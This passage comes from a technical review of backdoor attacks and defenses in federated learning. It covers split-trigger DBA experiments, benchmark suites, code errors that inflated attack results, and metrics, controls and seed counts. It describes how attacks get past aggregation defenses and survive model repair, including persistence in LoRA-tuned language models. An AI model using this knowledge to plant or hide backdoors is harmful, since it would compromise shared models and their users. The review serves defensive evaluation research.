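The evidence is strongest for the effect of adding attackers, which appeared in all the main runs. The corner results, the FCBA test and the recreation of DBA's single-shot test come from 365 runs that Lian and colleagues added after they knew the main results and label exploratory. Each comparison has five seeds, except one that has four because a run failed. Even if all five seeds agree in direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiments cover only patch triggers on images, with FedAvg as the training method, so they don't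 test whether splitting helps with a trigger made of words or one that the attackers optimize during training.

### What the model learns from the pieces

In BackFed, Dao and colleagues describe DBA as an attack in which the model assembles the pieces of a trigger and responds only to the complete trigger. Xie, Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 4 that the model classified as a 2 when the image carried all four pieces, but not when it carried only one.

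Lian and colleagues tested all 15 combinations of the four pieces. None of their models met their strict definition of a composite trigger, which requires at least 80% attack success with all the pieces and at most 20% with any smaller combination.

In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the most effective piece alone had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone reached an attack success rate of at least 80%. Training on pieces therefore plants several triggers that each partly work.

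A defense might suppress the full trigger but leave a single piece of it working, which a test with only the full trigger would miss. None of the repair methods that Lian and colleagues tried left a piece working after removing the full trigger, so this is only a possibility so far. Checking for it requires no further training, only more test images with different stamps.

### DBA under random sampling

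Dao and colleagues had already cast doubt on DBA. In their tests with random sampling, it did worse than a fixed pattern on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with equal numbers of attackers and equal total trigger size. They attribute this to a loss of coordination, because updates for different pieces of the trigger no longer reinforce one another when the attackers take part in different rounds. When they forced the attackers to take part as in the original paper, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

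Random sampling rarely selects the attackers together. With four attackers among 100 clients and ten clients sampled per round, two or more attackers are selected together in about 5% of rounds, and all four in about one round in 18,700. Yet in the experiments by Lian and colleagues, the split trigger reached 86.4% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, almost the same as the whole trigger, so the pieces probably don't need to arrive in the same round.

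Forcing the attackers into every round hardly changed this comparison. The split trigger was then 0.5 points ahead at the end of the attack and 6.0 points behind after 100 rounds, compared with 0.6 and 9.6 points behind under random sampling. The number of malicious updates was the same on average. If it were not, forced participation would strengthen a fixed pattern too. To show that DBA depends on coordination, a test would have to force participation in both attacks and find that DBA gained more.

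DBA may have failed on FEMNIST for a simpler reason. Splitting the 4 × 4 trigger four ways would leave only four pixels per piece, and Xie, Huang and colleagues found that very small pieces did poorly on MNIST. The model is also a small convolutional network, and Lian and colleagues saw split triggers fail on similar networks when the attackers trained for too few epochs. Repeating the FEMNIST test with longer training for the attackers would help identify the cause.

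### How fifteen papers use the attack

DBA's strength depends so much on its settings that readers can tell little about how hard a test was from the attack's name alone. Lian and colleagues examined 15 peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 that use DBA as a baseline, 11 on defenses and four on attacks.

| What the papers report | Papers |
|---|---|
| Don't say how many clients run DBA | 4 of 15 |
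| Don't say whether the attackers are forced into rounds or sampled | 8 of 15 |
| State whether DBA's updates are scaled | 1 of 15 |
| Deliberately run the whole trigger with the same number of attackers | 1 of 15 |
| Test single pieces | 0 of 15 |

Three more papers include a whole-trigger attack with the same number of attackers as DBA, but don't present it as a comparison. Readers could use those results as the missing baseline if the other settings match.

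The settings that the papers do report vary widely. The RLR paper has four attackers among 40 clients, the FedREDefense paper 28 among 100, and the FedGame paper six among ten, all taking part. "Robust to DBA" can therefore refer to a malicious share of 10% or 60%. The omissions are common among papers that others cite and copy. They may be more or less common in the whole field, because Lian and colleagues selected well-known papers from leading venues rather than a random sample.

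The evidence for the claim that DBA lasts longer has a similar gap, since 12 of the 19 studies in Lian and colleagues' review report no training after the attackers leave.

### Triggers that a real image could not carry

A well-designed comparison still fails if the code doesn't do what the paper describes. For BackFed, Dao and colleagues reviewed the official code of several attacks and found errors that inflated the attacks' reported performance.

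The most widespread error is adding the trigger after the image has been normalized, which Dao and colleagues found in the code of most attacks. Programs usually normalize an image before it enters the network, for example by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. A real attacker changes the image before this step.

Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Normalization turns black into −2 and white into 2. Code that adds a "white" patch by writing 1 into the normalized image produces a light gray of 0.75. Code that writes 3 produces 1.25, which is brighter than white and can't exist in an image file. In both cases, the tested trigger differs from the one in the paper. If the program also crops or flips training images at random, a trigger added afterward always stays in the same place, which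 makes it easier to learn. Dao and colleagues don't report the size of this error's effect separately.

They also report that A3FL's code limits poisoned images to values between −2 and 2, although valid inputs lie between 0 and 1. The wider range helps an optimized trigger because it allows pixel values that no camera produces. After they corrected the range, the attack became much less efficient, though they give no figure.

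Whether the original range was wrong depends on the preprocessing. If the program only scales pixels to between 0 and 1, then −2 to 2 is four times as wide as the valid range. If it also subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, as in the example above, −2 to 2 is almost exactly the valid range. Changing the range to 0 to 1 would then weaken the attack by restricting the attacker to shades between medium and light gray. A correction to someone else's code therefore needs the same checks as the original code.

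One test detects both kinds of error. The tester saves the triggered images as ordinary image files, loads them through the normal test program and measures attack success again. Image files can't hold impossible pixel values, and the program normalizes the images only after the trigger has been added. If the success rate falls noticeably, the earlier figure depended on something a real attacker couldn't do.

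### Tests that reuse the training data

Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's evaluation code used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor. A model can memorize the poisoned images without learning to respond to the trigger on new ones, so the measured success rate may be too high. They don't report how much the rate falls when the training and test data are separate.

The error matters less when comparing Neurotoxin with an ordinary backdoor if both were tested on the same reused images. Both rates could be too high, but the difference between them could still be right unless one method relies more on memorization. A program can detect the overlap by computing a hash, or fingerprint, of every image before adding the trigger and counting the hashes that occur in both sets; there should be none.

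Dao and colleagues also point out that this evaluation relabeled images from only one class, whereas most studies attack all classes. This choice is legitimate but makes the results hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, it means that the attack is tested on 1,000 images instead of 9,000 and that the model has to learn a narrower rule.

### Broken defenses

An attack can also look strong because its designers tested it against a faulty copy of a defense. 3DFed is an attack built to evade detection, partly by sending decoy models. Dao and colleagues found mistakes in how 3DFed's code calculates distances between clusters for the DeepSight defense. The mistakes greatly reduced DeepSight's ability to detect malicious updates, so 3DFed's success against this faulty version is weak evidence that the attack is stealthy.

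Researchers who reimplement a defense should first reproduce a result from its original paper. They can also test it on a small artificial example with a known answer, such as eight nearly identical updates and two that are far away. The calculated distances should separate the two groups, and changing the order of the clients should not change the decision.

Lian and colleagues found an error in their own code, corrected it and described it in detail. ResNet-18 and their version of VGG-11 use batch normalization, whose layers keep a running mean and variance of the values passing through them. These statistics are sent with the model, but they aren't weights that training adjusts. The first version of the code passed the statistics through the defenses along with the weights.

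Adding random noise to a small variance can make it negative, and the network then fails when it takes the square root. All 20 runs of FLAME with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 broke down after six to eight rounds. In a later diagnostic run with VGG-11, clipping and noise produced negative variances within 14 rounds. The error also made noise look far more harmful than it was. At one noise level, ResNet-18 lost 19.9 points of clean accuracy with the faulty code and 2.1 with the corrected code, which excludes the statistics from the defense and averages them over the accepted clients.

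The crashes were easy to notice, but the error also distorted the results of runs that finished normally. After the correction, attack success fell under Multi-Krum and rose under FLTrust, which now accepted about 60% of malicious updates instead of 26%. The error had made Multi-Krum look too weak and FLTrust too strong, so readers couldn't have corrected for it by assuming a bias in one direction.

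Two checks would expose this kind of error. The tester can print the name of every value that enters the defense's calculation, which would show whether the running statistics are among them. The tester can also run each defense for a few dozen rounds without attackers and stop if any variance turns negative or clean accuracy drops sharply.

Researchers tend to look for bugs more often when their method fails than when it works, so errors that favor a new attack or defense are more likely to remain at publication. These checks are therefore most useful on the results that look best.

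### What a comparison should report

Lian and colleagues end with a checklist for attacks that use several clients. In practice, it asks a paper to report the following.

- **Participation:** the number of malicious clients and how many of their updates enter each round.
- **Budget:** the malicious updates, poisoned examples, aggregation weight and trigger pixels of every attack, with a statement of which of these match.
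- **Baseline:** the same attackers with the whole trigger in the same layout, plus a strong attack by a single client.
- **Layout and training:** where the pieces are, how far apart they are and how many local epochs the attackers train for.
- **Pieces:** attack success for each piece and for combinations, both with and without the defense.
- **Persistence:** attack success after a stated number of rounds without attackers.
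- **Side effects and filtering:** clean accuracy at every time when the paper reports attack success, and the share of malicious updates that the defense lets in.
- **Seeds:** the result for each seed, because a split trigger often either works or fails completely and an average hides this.

The program should log the budget during the run, because settings that look equal in a configuration file can deliver different amounts of poison. In Lian and colleagues' logs for the main experiment, 115 of the 120 sets of runs they compared had exactly equal updates, poisoned examples and weight. The other five included a run that had crashed.

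The matched baseline is useful for other attacks too. A comparison between an optimized trigger and a fixed one should give both attacks the same malicious clients, sampling sequence and training time. If the optimized attack needs extra training, the comparison should include a fixed trigger with the same amount of extra training. This requires one more set of runs, but without it readers can't tell whether the optimized trigger or the extra training made the attack stronger.

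## Metrics, timing and repeated runs

Two testers can run the same attack on the same defense and reach opposite conclusions if one reports the average attack success rate (ASR) at the end of the attack and the other reports the peak. The conclusion also depends on when the attack starts, how long the tester keeps measuring afterward and how many times they repeat the run.

### What each metric measures

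| Metric | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Late ASR | Average ASR over the last rounds of the attack window | How well does the trigger work after a long attack? |
| Peak ASR | Highest ASR in any round | How bad is the worst model the server could release? |
| Lifespan | Rounds after the attack with ASR above a threshold, usually 50% | How long does the backdoor outlast the attacker? |
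| Clean accuracy without an attack | Accuracy of a model trained with the defense on and no attackers | What does the defense cost when nobody attacks? |
| Precision | Share of flagged updates that are malicious | Can the server trust an alarm? |
| Recall | Share of malicious updates that the defense flags | How much poison does the filter stop? |
| False-positive rate | Share of honest updates that the defense flags | How many honest clients does it exclude? |
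| Per-client and per-class accuracy | Clean accuracy for each client's data and for each class | Who bears the cost? |
| Run time | Seconds per round for the server, and for attackers next to honest clients | Can both sides finish in time? |

In the running example, Dao and colleagues average the late ASR over the last 30 of 300 attack rounds and take the peak ASR over all rounds, including those after the attack. They compute precision and recall only over rounds with a malicious client, and the false-positive rate only over rounds without one.

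### A low average and a peak of 100%

RLR reverses the server's step on weights where clients disagree. Against the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, its late ASR was 11.3%, the second-best among the seven robust aggregation rules that Dao and colleagues tested. But its ASR peaked at 100%, the worst of the seven, while undefended FedAvg never went above 70.5%.

The lifespan is just as hard to reconcile with the late ASR. If ASR averages 11.3% over 30 rounds, at most six of those rounds can be above 50%, yet the reported lifespan is 97 rounds. The edge-case attack had a lifespan of 133 rounds, but its late ASR of 2.8% allows at most one round above 50%. ASR must therefore have risen at the very end of the attack or after it. A paper should plot ASR for every round and state whether its lifespan ends at the first drop below the threshold or counts every later round above it.

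A peak ASR of 100% may not indicate a backdoor. RLR peaked at 100% under all five attacks, including the distributed trigger, which never exceeded 46.1% without a defense. If training becomes unstable and the model briefly labels every image as the target class, ASR is 100% with or without a trigger. If it labels every image as another class, ASR is zero. Clean accuracy from the same round would reveal either case, as would the share of untriggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

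Chen and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting ASR from the final round alone. The backdoor and the main task often conflict, so both ASR and clean accuracy fluctuate, and the last round may be a lucky one. They propose reporting the mean and the spread over the last 10% of rounds. For W rounds, these are

μ = (1/W) · Σ ASRₜ and σ = √((1/W) · Σ (ASRₜ − μ)²)

An ASR that stays at 60% and one that alternates between 20% and 100% have the same mean, but their standard deviations are 0 and 40 points. Chen and colleagues' printed formulas need a small correction because they sum over one more round than they divide by. With 100 rounds, a constant ASR of 95% would come out as 104.5%. Chen and colleagues also call the second quantity a variance, although it is a standard deviation.

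They measure harm to the main task in the same way. For untargeted attacks, they subtract the poisoned model's accuracy from that of a normally trained model in the same round, then report the mean and spread of the difference. For backdoors, they report the mean and spread of clean accuracy, reasoning that an attack that visibly damages the main task is not stealthy. However, averages over late rounds can miss brief damage. When Dao and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier, its clean accuracy fell by more than 3% in the first attack round, which an operator watching accuracy might have noticed, and then gradually recovered.

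### Catching attackers without stopping the attack

In Dao and colleagues' test of IBA, the attack that trains a network to generate its trigger, Multi-Krum flagged 81.8% of the malicious updates, but ASR was still 100%. Against the fixed trigger, it flagged 83.0% and held ASR to 12.2%. Each attack sent about 300 malicious updates, so roughly 50 to 55 got through in both cases, and the number of missed updates can't explain the difference in ASR.

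Precision and recall also need a baseline. In the running example, the rounds with at least one attacker contain an average of 1.49 malicious updates out of ten. A defense that flags clients at random therefore has a precision of 14.9%, as does one that flags every client. FLAME's precision against the fixed trigger was 4.1%, which is worse than flagging at random. It mostly removed updates from honest clients, and ASR rose from 58.2% with FedAvg to 84.2% with FLAME.

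Recall alone can make a poor detector look nearly perfect. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a test task in the model to expose backdoored updates, had a recall of 99.3% against IBA, but its precision was 13.5%, about what it would get by flagging every client.

Detection scores also depend on whether the tester counts updates or clients. FLDetector had a precision of 40% and a recall of 20% against each of the five attacks, as it would if it flagged five clients once and two of them were among the ten attackers. The other filters make a new decision in every round, so their scores may not be comparable with FLDetector's.

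A defense can also admit many malicious updates and still work. On CIFAR-10, Lian and colleagues found that FLTrust admitted 63.5% of the malicious updates that carried the whole trigger, while FLAME admitted 21.8%. Yet ASR was 20.6% under FLTrust and 27.7% under FLAME. FLTrust gives suspicious updates less weight and rescales them, so an admitted update may have little influence. For defenses that reweight updates, papers should report the total weight of the malicious updates as well as the share admitted.

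### The unpoisoned control

Optimized triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning, which helps explain IBA's success against Multi-Krum. Filtering out malicious updates doesn't remove the weaknesses that these triggers exploit.

A test with optimized triggers therefore needs a control. The tester repeats the run with the same seeds and the same defense, but the malicious clients submit honest updates. They still optimize their trigger against each model they receive, for as many steps as in the real attack. If A is the ASR in the attacked run and C is the ASR in the control, the effect of poisoning is

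excess = A − C

relative excess = (A − C) / (1 − C)

The relative excess is the excess, A − C, divided by the largest excess possible, 100% − C. With C = 60% and A = 100%, the excess is 40 points and the relative excess is 100%. If a defense brings A down to 65%, the excess is 5 points and the relative excess is 12.5%. The defense has removed 35 of the 40 points that poisoning added, even though an ASR of 65% looks like failure. The relative excess becomes unreliable when C is close to 100%, so papers should also report A and C.

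The tester can also compare the two runs image by image. Suppose that, out of 9,000 triggered images, the control assigns 5,400 to the target class and the attacked model assigns 5,850. The net gain of 450 could be 800 images that only the attacked model assigns to the target class, minus 350 that only the control does.

For a fixed patch, C is usually small. Dao and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 74% when the attack began. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would classify about 3% of images from other classes as the target class without any trigger. Krum's 5.1% against the fixed trigger is therefore close to the rate expected from ordinary errors alone.

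It would be wrong to subtract 60% from every IBA result, because that figure was measured before the attack and the attackers keep training their generator afterward. BackdoorIndicator's results suggest that the right control could be much higher. With a recall of 99.3%, the defense missed only about two of IBA's malicious updates in 300 rounds, yet ASR still reached 100%. It missed about 20 from A3FL, which optimizes a small patch, and ASR was only 17.2%. IBA may hardly need poisoning when it has this long to train its trigger, while A3FL seems to depend on it. Confirming this would require a control run for each attack.

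Controls with and without the defense measure different things. A filter can at best reduce A to C, whereas a defense that makes the model itself more robust lowers C. Dao and colleagues suspect that RLR does this by weakening the link between the target class and the features that optimized triggers imitate.

The usual 50% threshold for lifespan also fails when C is above 50%, because ASR would stay above the threshold even if the poison disappeared completely. IBA's lifespan of 299 rounds under most defenses may therefore be weak evidence of persistence. A better measure is the time until the excess of ASR over C falls to half its value at the end of the attack. With C = 60% and A = 100%, that is the time until ASR drops below 80%.

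### Accuracy, and who loses it

A defense can have far greater drawbacks than its ASR suggests. These are Dao and colleagues' results without an attack. They list the results under FEMNIST, although the table itself has no dataset label.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Aggregation time |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.8% | 0.35 s |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 0.40 s |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 0.36 s |
| RFA | 68.9% | 0.39 s |
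| Krum | 68.2% | 0.44 s |
| Median | 54.1% | 0.33 s |
| RLR | 27.9% | 0.37 s |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% | 0.58 s |

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) presented RLR as a lightweight defense in *Defending Against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*. Its run time supports that description, but RLR lowered accuracy by 46.9 points here.

Dao and colleagues trained these models from scratch with the defense on, but they started the attack experiments from a model already trained with FedAvg. RLR's accuracy and ASR therefore come from different models, and anyone who puts them side by side in a table should say so. Testers can avoid this problem by also reporting clean accuracy in the rounds where they measure ASR.

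Overall accuracy can hide losses that fall on a few people. Suppose a filter keeps rejecting the clients who hold most of the truck images, and accuracy on trucks drops from 90% to 40%. Trucks are a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so overall accuracy falls by only five points. For this reason, Khan and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class, especially on imbalanced data. They also recommend reporting results for each client, which only 4% of the papers they surveyed do. When all clients share one model, the tester can measure its accuracy on held-out data from each client and report the median and the worst tenth.

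In decentralized learning, every client has its own model, so accuracy can vary more between clients. Bouchiha and colleagues report the accuracy of the worst-off honest client as well as the average. On smartphone motion data, a defense called UBAR rejected so many honest updates that the worst-off honest client's accuracy fell to 76%, and it didn't fully contain the attack.

Run time depends on the number of clients. Krum compares every pair of updates, which is 45 comparisons for ten clients and 4,950 for 100, so a time measured in a small simulation doesn't carry over directly to a large deployment. The attackers' time also matters. In the later version of their benchmark, Dao and colleagues found that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training that a server with a time limit could exclude them, so a paper should say whether the simulated server enforces a deadline.

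### When the attack starts and stops

Starting from a converged model saves computing time and gives every defense the same initial weights. It also represents the case where an attacker joins a system already in use. But in a cross-silo federation, a dishonest hospital may take part from the first round, when honest updates are large and the model changes quickly. Those updates might overwrite an early backdoor, or the attacker might benefit from the extra time, so a cross-silo test should include a run from scratch.

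If the starting model comes from FedAvg, the defense needs a warm-up period without an attack so that training can adjust to it. Dao and colleagues set this at 15% of the earlier training, or 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. A norm clip, for instance, limits how far the model moves in one round, which changes how far clients' updates differ from the model in the next. Without a warm-up, the tester would measure this adjustment together with the attack's effect. A warm-up also helps defenses that learn from clients' past behavior, because it gives them a clean history that a real attacker might not allow. Running those defenses with and without a warm-up would show how much they depend on it.

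The attack window should be long enough for ASR to level off under FedAvg. If ASR is still rising when the attack stops, late ASR mostly measures how fast the attack implants the backdoor, so a defense that only delays the backdoor would appear to prevent it.

Lian and colleagues use "exposure" for attack success during the attack and "persistence" for the success that remains afterward. They measure persistence from the last round that includes a malicious update, which can come well before the end of the attack window. With one attacker among 100 clients and ten clients sampled per round, an average of nine attack-free rounds pass between the last malicious update and the end of the window. They report ASR after 0, 25, 50 and 100 honest rounds, which gives more information than a single lifespan value.

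When a backdoor outlasts the experiment, the tester knows only its minimum lifespan, which statisticians call a censored value. Bouchiha and colleagues label these values, but averaging them with complete ones can still mislead. On one of their networks, the backdoor lasted an average of 36.3 rounds under the trimmed mean over three seeds, and this average is marked as censored. Two runs that were still backdoored after 50 rounds and one that recovered after nine would give that average. Listing the three values would show whether that happened. On CIFAR-100, most defenses lowered IBA's peak ASR compared with CIFAR-10, but the backdoor still lasted more than 40 rounds under nearly all of them. Bouchiha and colleagues warn that the lower peak misleadingly suggests robustness.

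### Learning rates and slow training

The server learning rate η affects how fast a backdoor enters the model and how fast it fades. A simple model shows why. Let b be the strength of the backdoor, a the average amount that poisoned updates add per round at η = 1, and λ the fraction that honest training erases. Then

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + η · (a − λbₜ)

The backdoor levels off at a/λ for any η, but η determines how long that takes. After the attack, a = 0 and b shrinks to 1 − ηλ of its previous value each round. If λ is 5%, the backdoor loses half its strength in about 14 rounds at η = 1, 27 rounds at η = 0.5 and 138 rounds at η = 0.1. Real training is less regular, but the pattern matches what Dao and colleagues observed with the fixed trigger.

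The first version of BackFed recommends a server rate of 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise between resisting the attack and recovering from it, but the later version recommends a low rate. A low rate makes sense against short attacks, which may end before the backdoor is established. If the attack lasts long enough, the simple model predicts that a low rate only delays the backdoor and then preserves it. Researchers should test a defense with at least two rates and use a longer attack and observation period for the lower one.

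Different server rates could also distort comparisons between defenses. With the median, late ASR for the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 was 59.5%, almost the same as FedAvg's 58.2%, but the lifespan was six rounds instead of 263. The median may help the model recover, but Dao and colleagues fixed the server rate at 0.1 only for defenses that use one, so a difference in step size may explain part of the gap.

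The honest clients' learning rate has a similar effect. In a test with ordinary data poisoning, *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* raised it from 0.05 to 0.5. Peak backdoor accuracy fell by 13.15 points and the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79.8%. A rate of 0.2 brought much of the benefit, with about the same main-task accuracy as 0.05. If the client rate is raised only in the runs with a defense, an improvement that FedAvg would also have shown at that rate could be attributed to the defense.

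For language models tuned with LoRA, the size of the added matrices also affects how long a backdoor lasts. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) found that an optimally implanted backdoor lasts longer when the matrices have a lower rank, meaning fewer trainable parameters. A backdoor that barely took hold may fade quickly at any rank.

Slow training algorithms such as FedSGD, in which clients send single gradients, give attackers more rounds to attack. Khan and colleagues ran FedSGD on MNIST for 2,000 rounds, whereas FedAvg reached 98% accuracy within 50. If 20 malicious clients take part in every round, they send 40,000 updates under FedSGD and 1,000 under FedAvg. Khan and colleagues think this longer exposure is why attacks damaged the trimmed mean more under FedSGD, and they recommend fast-converging algorithms. Chen and colleagues use only FedAvg, partly because most of the industrial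 platforms they reviewed rely on it.

The number of rounds may be only part of the explanation, because FedSGD's single gradients also differ in size and direction from FedAvg's updates after local training. Comparing the two algorithms after equal numbers of malicious updates would help separate these effects. FLDetector missed more of Khan and colleagues' adaptive attackers under FedAvg than under FedSGD, so FedAvg isn't always easier to defend.

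### How many runs are enough

The partition, the choice of malicious clients, the clients sampled in each round and the order of the training data all vary randomly between runs. One seed should control all of these, and every defense should run on the same seeds. The tester then compares two defenses within each seed. If their results have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8 across seeds, this paired comparison needs a fifth as many runs as an unpaired one to reach the same precision.

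Even with a large test set, a benchmark needs repeated runs with different seeds. With 9,000 triggered images and an ASR near 50%, the standard error is about half a percentage point, but this covers only the measurement of one finished model. Another seed might produce a model with an ASR 40 points lower. The last 30 rounds of a run are not 30 independent results either, since each round's model starts from the previous one.

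Averages are especially misleading when a backdoor either takes hold or fails. Suppose five runs end with ASRs of 96%, 94%, 2%, 95% and 1%. The mean is 57.6%, but no run came close to that. Listing the values and stating that the backdoor took hold in three of five runs is more useful. Lian and colleagues saw this pattern with split triggers, so they report the mean difference, the range over seeds and the number of seeds whose differences have the same sign.

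If one defense beats another on all five seeds, that is still weak evidence by itself. A sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, the chance that five coin tosses all land the same way. With three seeds, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25. Winning on all six of six seeds gives 0.031, and winning on eight of nine gives 0.039. A t-test can produce smaller values from five seeds because it uses the size of the differences, but it assumes the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which they don't when outcomes are all-or-nothing.

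A defense that stops the backdoor in every one of a few runs may still have a high failure rate. If it succeeds in all n runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45% after five runs, 26% after ten and 9.5% after 30. These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If every run starts from the same pretrained model, the results may not hold for another model, so some seeds should start from their own checkpoint.

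### Equal tuning

Whoever tries more settings for an attack or defense tends to get a better result by luck alone. If ten settings are equally good and chance moves each result by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the ten will look about 15 points better than a typical one. Reporting the best of several runs has the same effect. According to Lian and colleagues, SATA, an attack with a split trigger, kept an ASR of 86.7% after 100 honest rounds, but that was the best of three runs.

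Tuning on one set of seeds and reporting results from another removes this advantage. Lian and colleagues used seed 0 only to choose settings, then fixed those settings and ran seeds 1 to 5 for their results. Even with separate seeds, though, the methods being compared can be tuned unequally. On small networks, their split trigger did worse than the whole trigger until they tuned it as carefully.

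An equal tuning budget means that every method, including the older defenses, gets the same number of trial runs and the same criterion for choosing its settings. Reusing the settings from the older defenses' original papers is convenient, but they may suit a different dataset, while the new defense has been tuned on the dataset used in the comparison.

However, attackers and defenders shouldn't have the same information. The operator of a real server doesn't know which attack to expect, so the tester should choose a defense's thresholds in runs without an attack, or with attacks that don't appear in the final test. One way is to use the strictest threshold that lowers accuracy by no more than a set amount, such as one point. This limit can reveal that a defense works only when it lowers accuracy by more than that. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, clipping with noise weak enough to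 lower accuracy by less than one point left ASR at 71.5%. The attacker should tune last, against the finished defense, with as many trial runs as the defender had.

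## What the benchmark suites find, and why they disagree

A benchmark suite runs many attacks and defenses in one code base, so defenses in the same table are tested with the same clients and data. Comparing tables from different suites is much harder. For example, FLAME lets a simple fixed trigger succeed 84% of the time in one suite but a similar trigger only 28% of the time in another study, even though both use the same dataset, network, number of clients and Dirichlet parameter.

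### The public suites

| Suite | Attacks and defenses | Tasks | Clients | Malicious share | Skewed partition | Backdoor measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLPoison, Zhang and colleagues | 15 and 17 | Images | 20 on CIFAR-10, all taking part | 20% on CIFAR-10; 10% to 48% in a sweep on MNIST | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | ASR, accuracy |
| BackFed, Dao and colleagues | 14 and 17 | Images, text | 100 on CIFAR-10, 10 sampled | 10% | Dirichlet, α = 0.5, or real users | Late and peak ASR, lifespan, detection scores, accuracy |
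| TFLlib, Chen and colleagues | Backdoors and untargeted attacks; no defenses tested | Images, text, tables | A random sample each round | 1% to 10% recommended | Dirichlet, α = 0.9 | Mean and spread of ASR and accuracy over late rounds |
| BackDFL, Bouchiha and colleagues | 11 and 14 | Images, motion data | 20, all taking part, no server | 15% | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | Highest and final ASR, lifespan, worst client's accuracy |

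The BackFed counts and results in this section come from its first version (July 2025). An older suite, *FedSecurity* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023), adds attack and defense modules to the FedML platform and also covers language models.

Few of these defenses have reached the software that companies use. Chen and colleagues reviewed 14 federated learning platforms, nine of them from industry, and found built-in protection against poisoning in only three. All three offer Krum, and two also offer Bulyan, which builds on it. The performance of the Krum family therefore still matters in practice, even though Krum is an older defense.

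### Results on defenses

CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and α = 0.5 is the only combination that three of the suites share. Lian and colleagues also used it in their study of split triggers. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Defense | FLPoison, average of seven attacks | BackFed, fixed patch | Lian and colleagues, whole trigger | BackDFL, Neurotoxin | BackDFL, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
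| None | 55.8 | 58.2 | 87.0 | – | – |
| Norm clipping | 58.3 | 48.9 | 71.5 (with noise) | 25.8 | 84.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.7 | 82.6 | – | 26.1 | 87.0 |
| Median | 59.2 | 59.5 | – | – | – |
| Krum | 10.5 | 5.1 | – | – | – |
| Multi-Krum | 8.2 | 12.2 | 9.4 | 20.5 | 79.3 |
| FLTrust | 45.1 | – | 20.6 | – | – |
| DeepSight | Failed to run | 68.2 | – | 22.3 | 78.2 |
| FLAME | 20.3 | 84.2 | 27.7 | 23.9 | 88.2 |

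The FLPoison column is for training with several local epochs. The BackDFL columns give the highest rate on any honest client, so they look worse than averages would.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,040 combinations of attack, defense, dataset, training algorithm and data skew. Which defense performed best depended on the type of attack. Against untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, FLTrust had the highest average accuracy, 72.0%, compared with 67.4% for FLAME and 57.2% for plain averaging. Against backdoors and targeted label flipping, Multi-Krum and Krum held the average attack success rate to about 9%, while FLTrust only reduced it from 57.9% to 46.3%.

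These averages need careful reading because two of the seven attacks, targeted label flipping and one that alternates between stealth and effect, rarely worked on CIFAR-10 at all. FLAME's average of 20.3% could mean that one attack succeeded every time and the other six hardly ever did. Multi-Krum's 8.2% is more reassuring because no single attack can have succeeded more than 57% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also rank defenses by a combined score, the fraction of clean accuracy that survives plus one minus the ASR. A perfect defense scores 2, and only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75. The score treats lost accuracy and backdoor success as equally bad, which a hospital or a keyboard maker would not. A defense that loses no accuracy but lets the backdoor succeed on a quarter of triggered images gets 1.75, the same as one that stops the backdoor but loses a quarter of the accuracy.

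In BackFed, FLAME did no better than plain averaging against any of the five attacks, and was clearly worse against three. Multi-Krum was the strongest filter overall. Dao and colleagues write that it held the edge-case attack below 20%, but their table gives 35.4%. They also write that the two optimized triggers defeated every filter, although the table shows that BackdoorIndicator held A3FL to 17.2%.

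Lian and colleagues found that Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 3% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 9% to 28% with the whole trigger but only 3% to 9% when the trigger was split among the attackers, so splitting it didn't help them get past these defenses.

Splitting the trigger did help the attack survive repair of the finished model with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, the split trigger still worked 58.4% of the time after the repair, compared with 35.4% for the whole trigger in the same layout. Before the repair, the split trigger was only 7.1 points ahead. Two simpler repairs, fine-tuning on clean images and pruning inactive units before fine-tuning, left the backdoors in place.

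BackDFL tests 13 defenses on two datasets, with IID and skewed clients, for a total of 52 cases per attack. In the table by Bouchiha and colleagues, ASR reached their 50% failure threshold in 40 cases under IBA, 18 under A3FL and 11 under Neurotoxin. FLAME and ABALANCE had the lowest average ASRs, at 34.1% and 34.7%. ABALANCE, their own modification of an existing defense, accepts a neighbor's model only if it lies within a distance that adapts to the models received.

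### Why FLAME fails in one suite

Excluding IBA, three of the four results for FLAME in the table lie between 20% and 28%, and Abacha and colleagues reported 1.8% with 20 clients. BackFed's 84.2% is the outlier. Its setup is closest to that of Lian and colleagues, who also sampled 10 of 100 clients and weighted them equally.

| Setting | Dao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 10 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
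| Attack window | 300 rounds | 200 rounds |
| Malicious updates, on average | 300 | 80 |
| Poisoned images per batch of 64 | 20 | 5 |
| Trigger | One patch, 25 pixels | Four bars, 24 pixels |
| Attackers' local training | Set in the code | 6 epochs; honest clients 2 |
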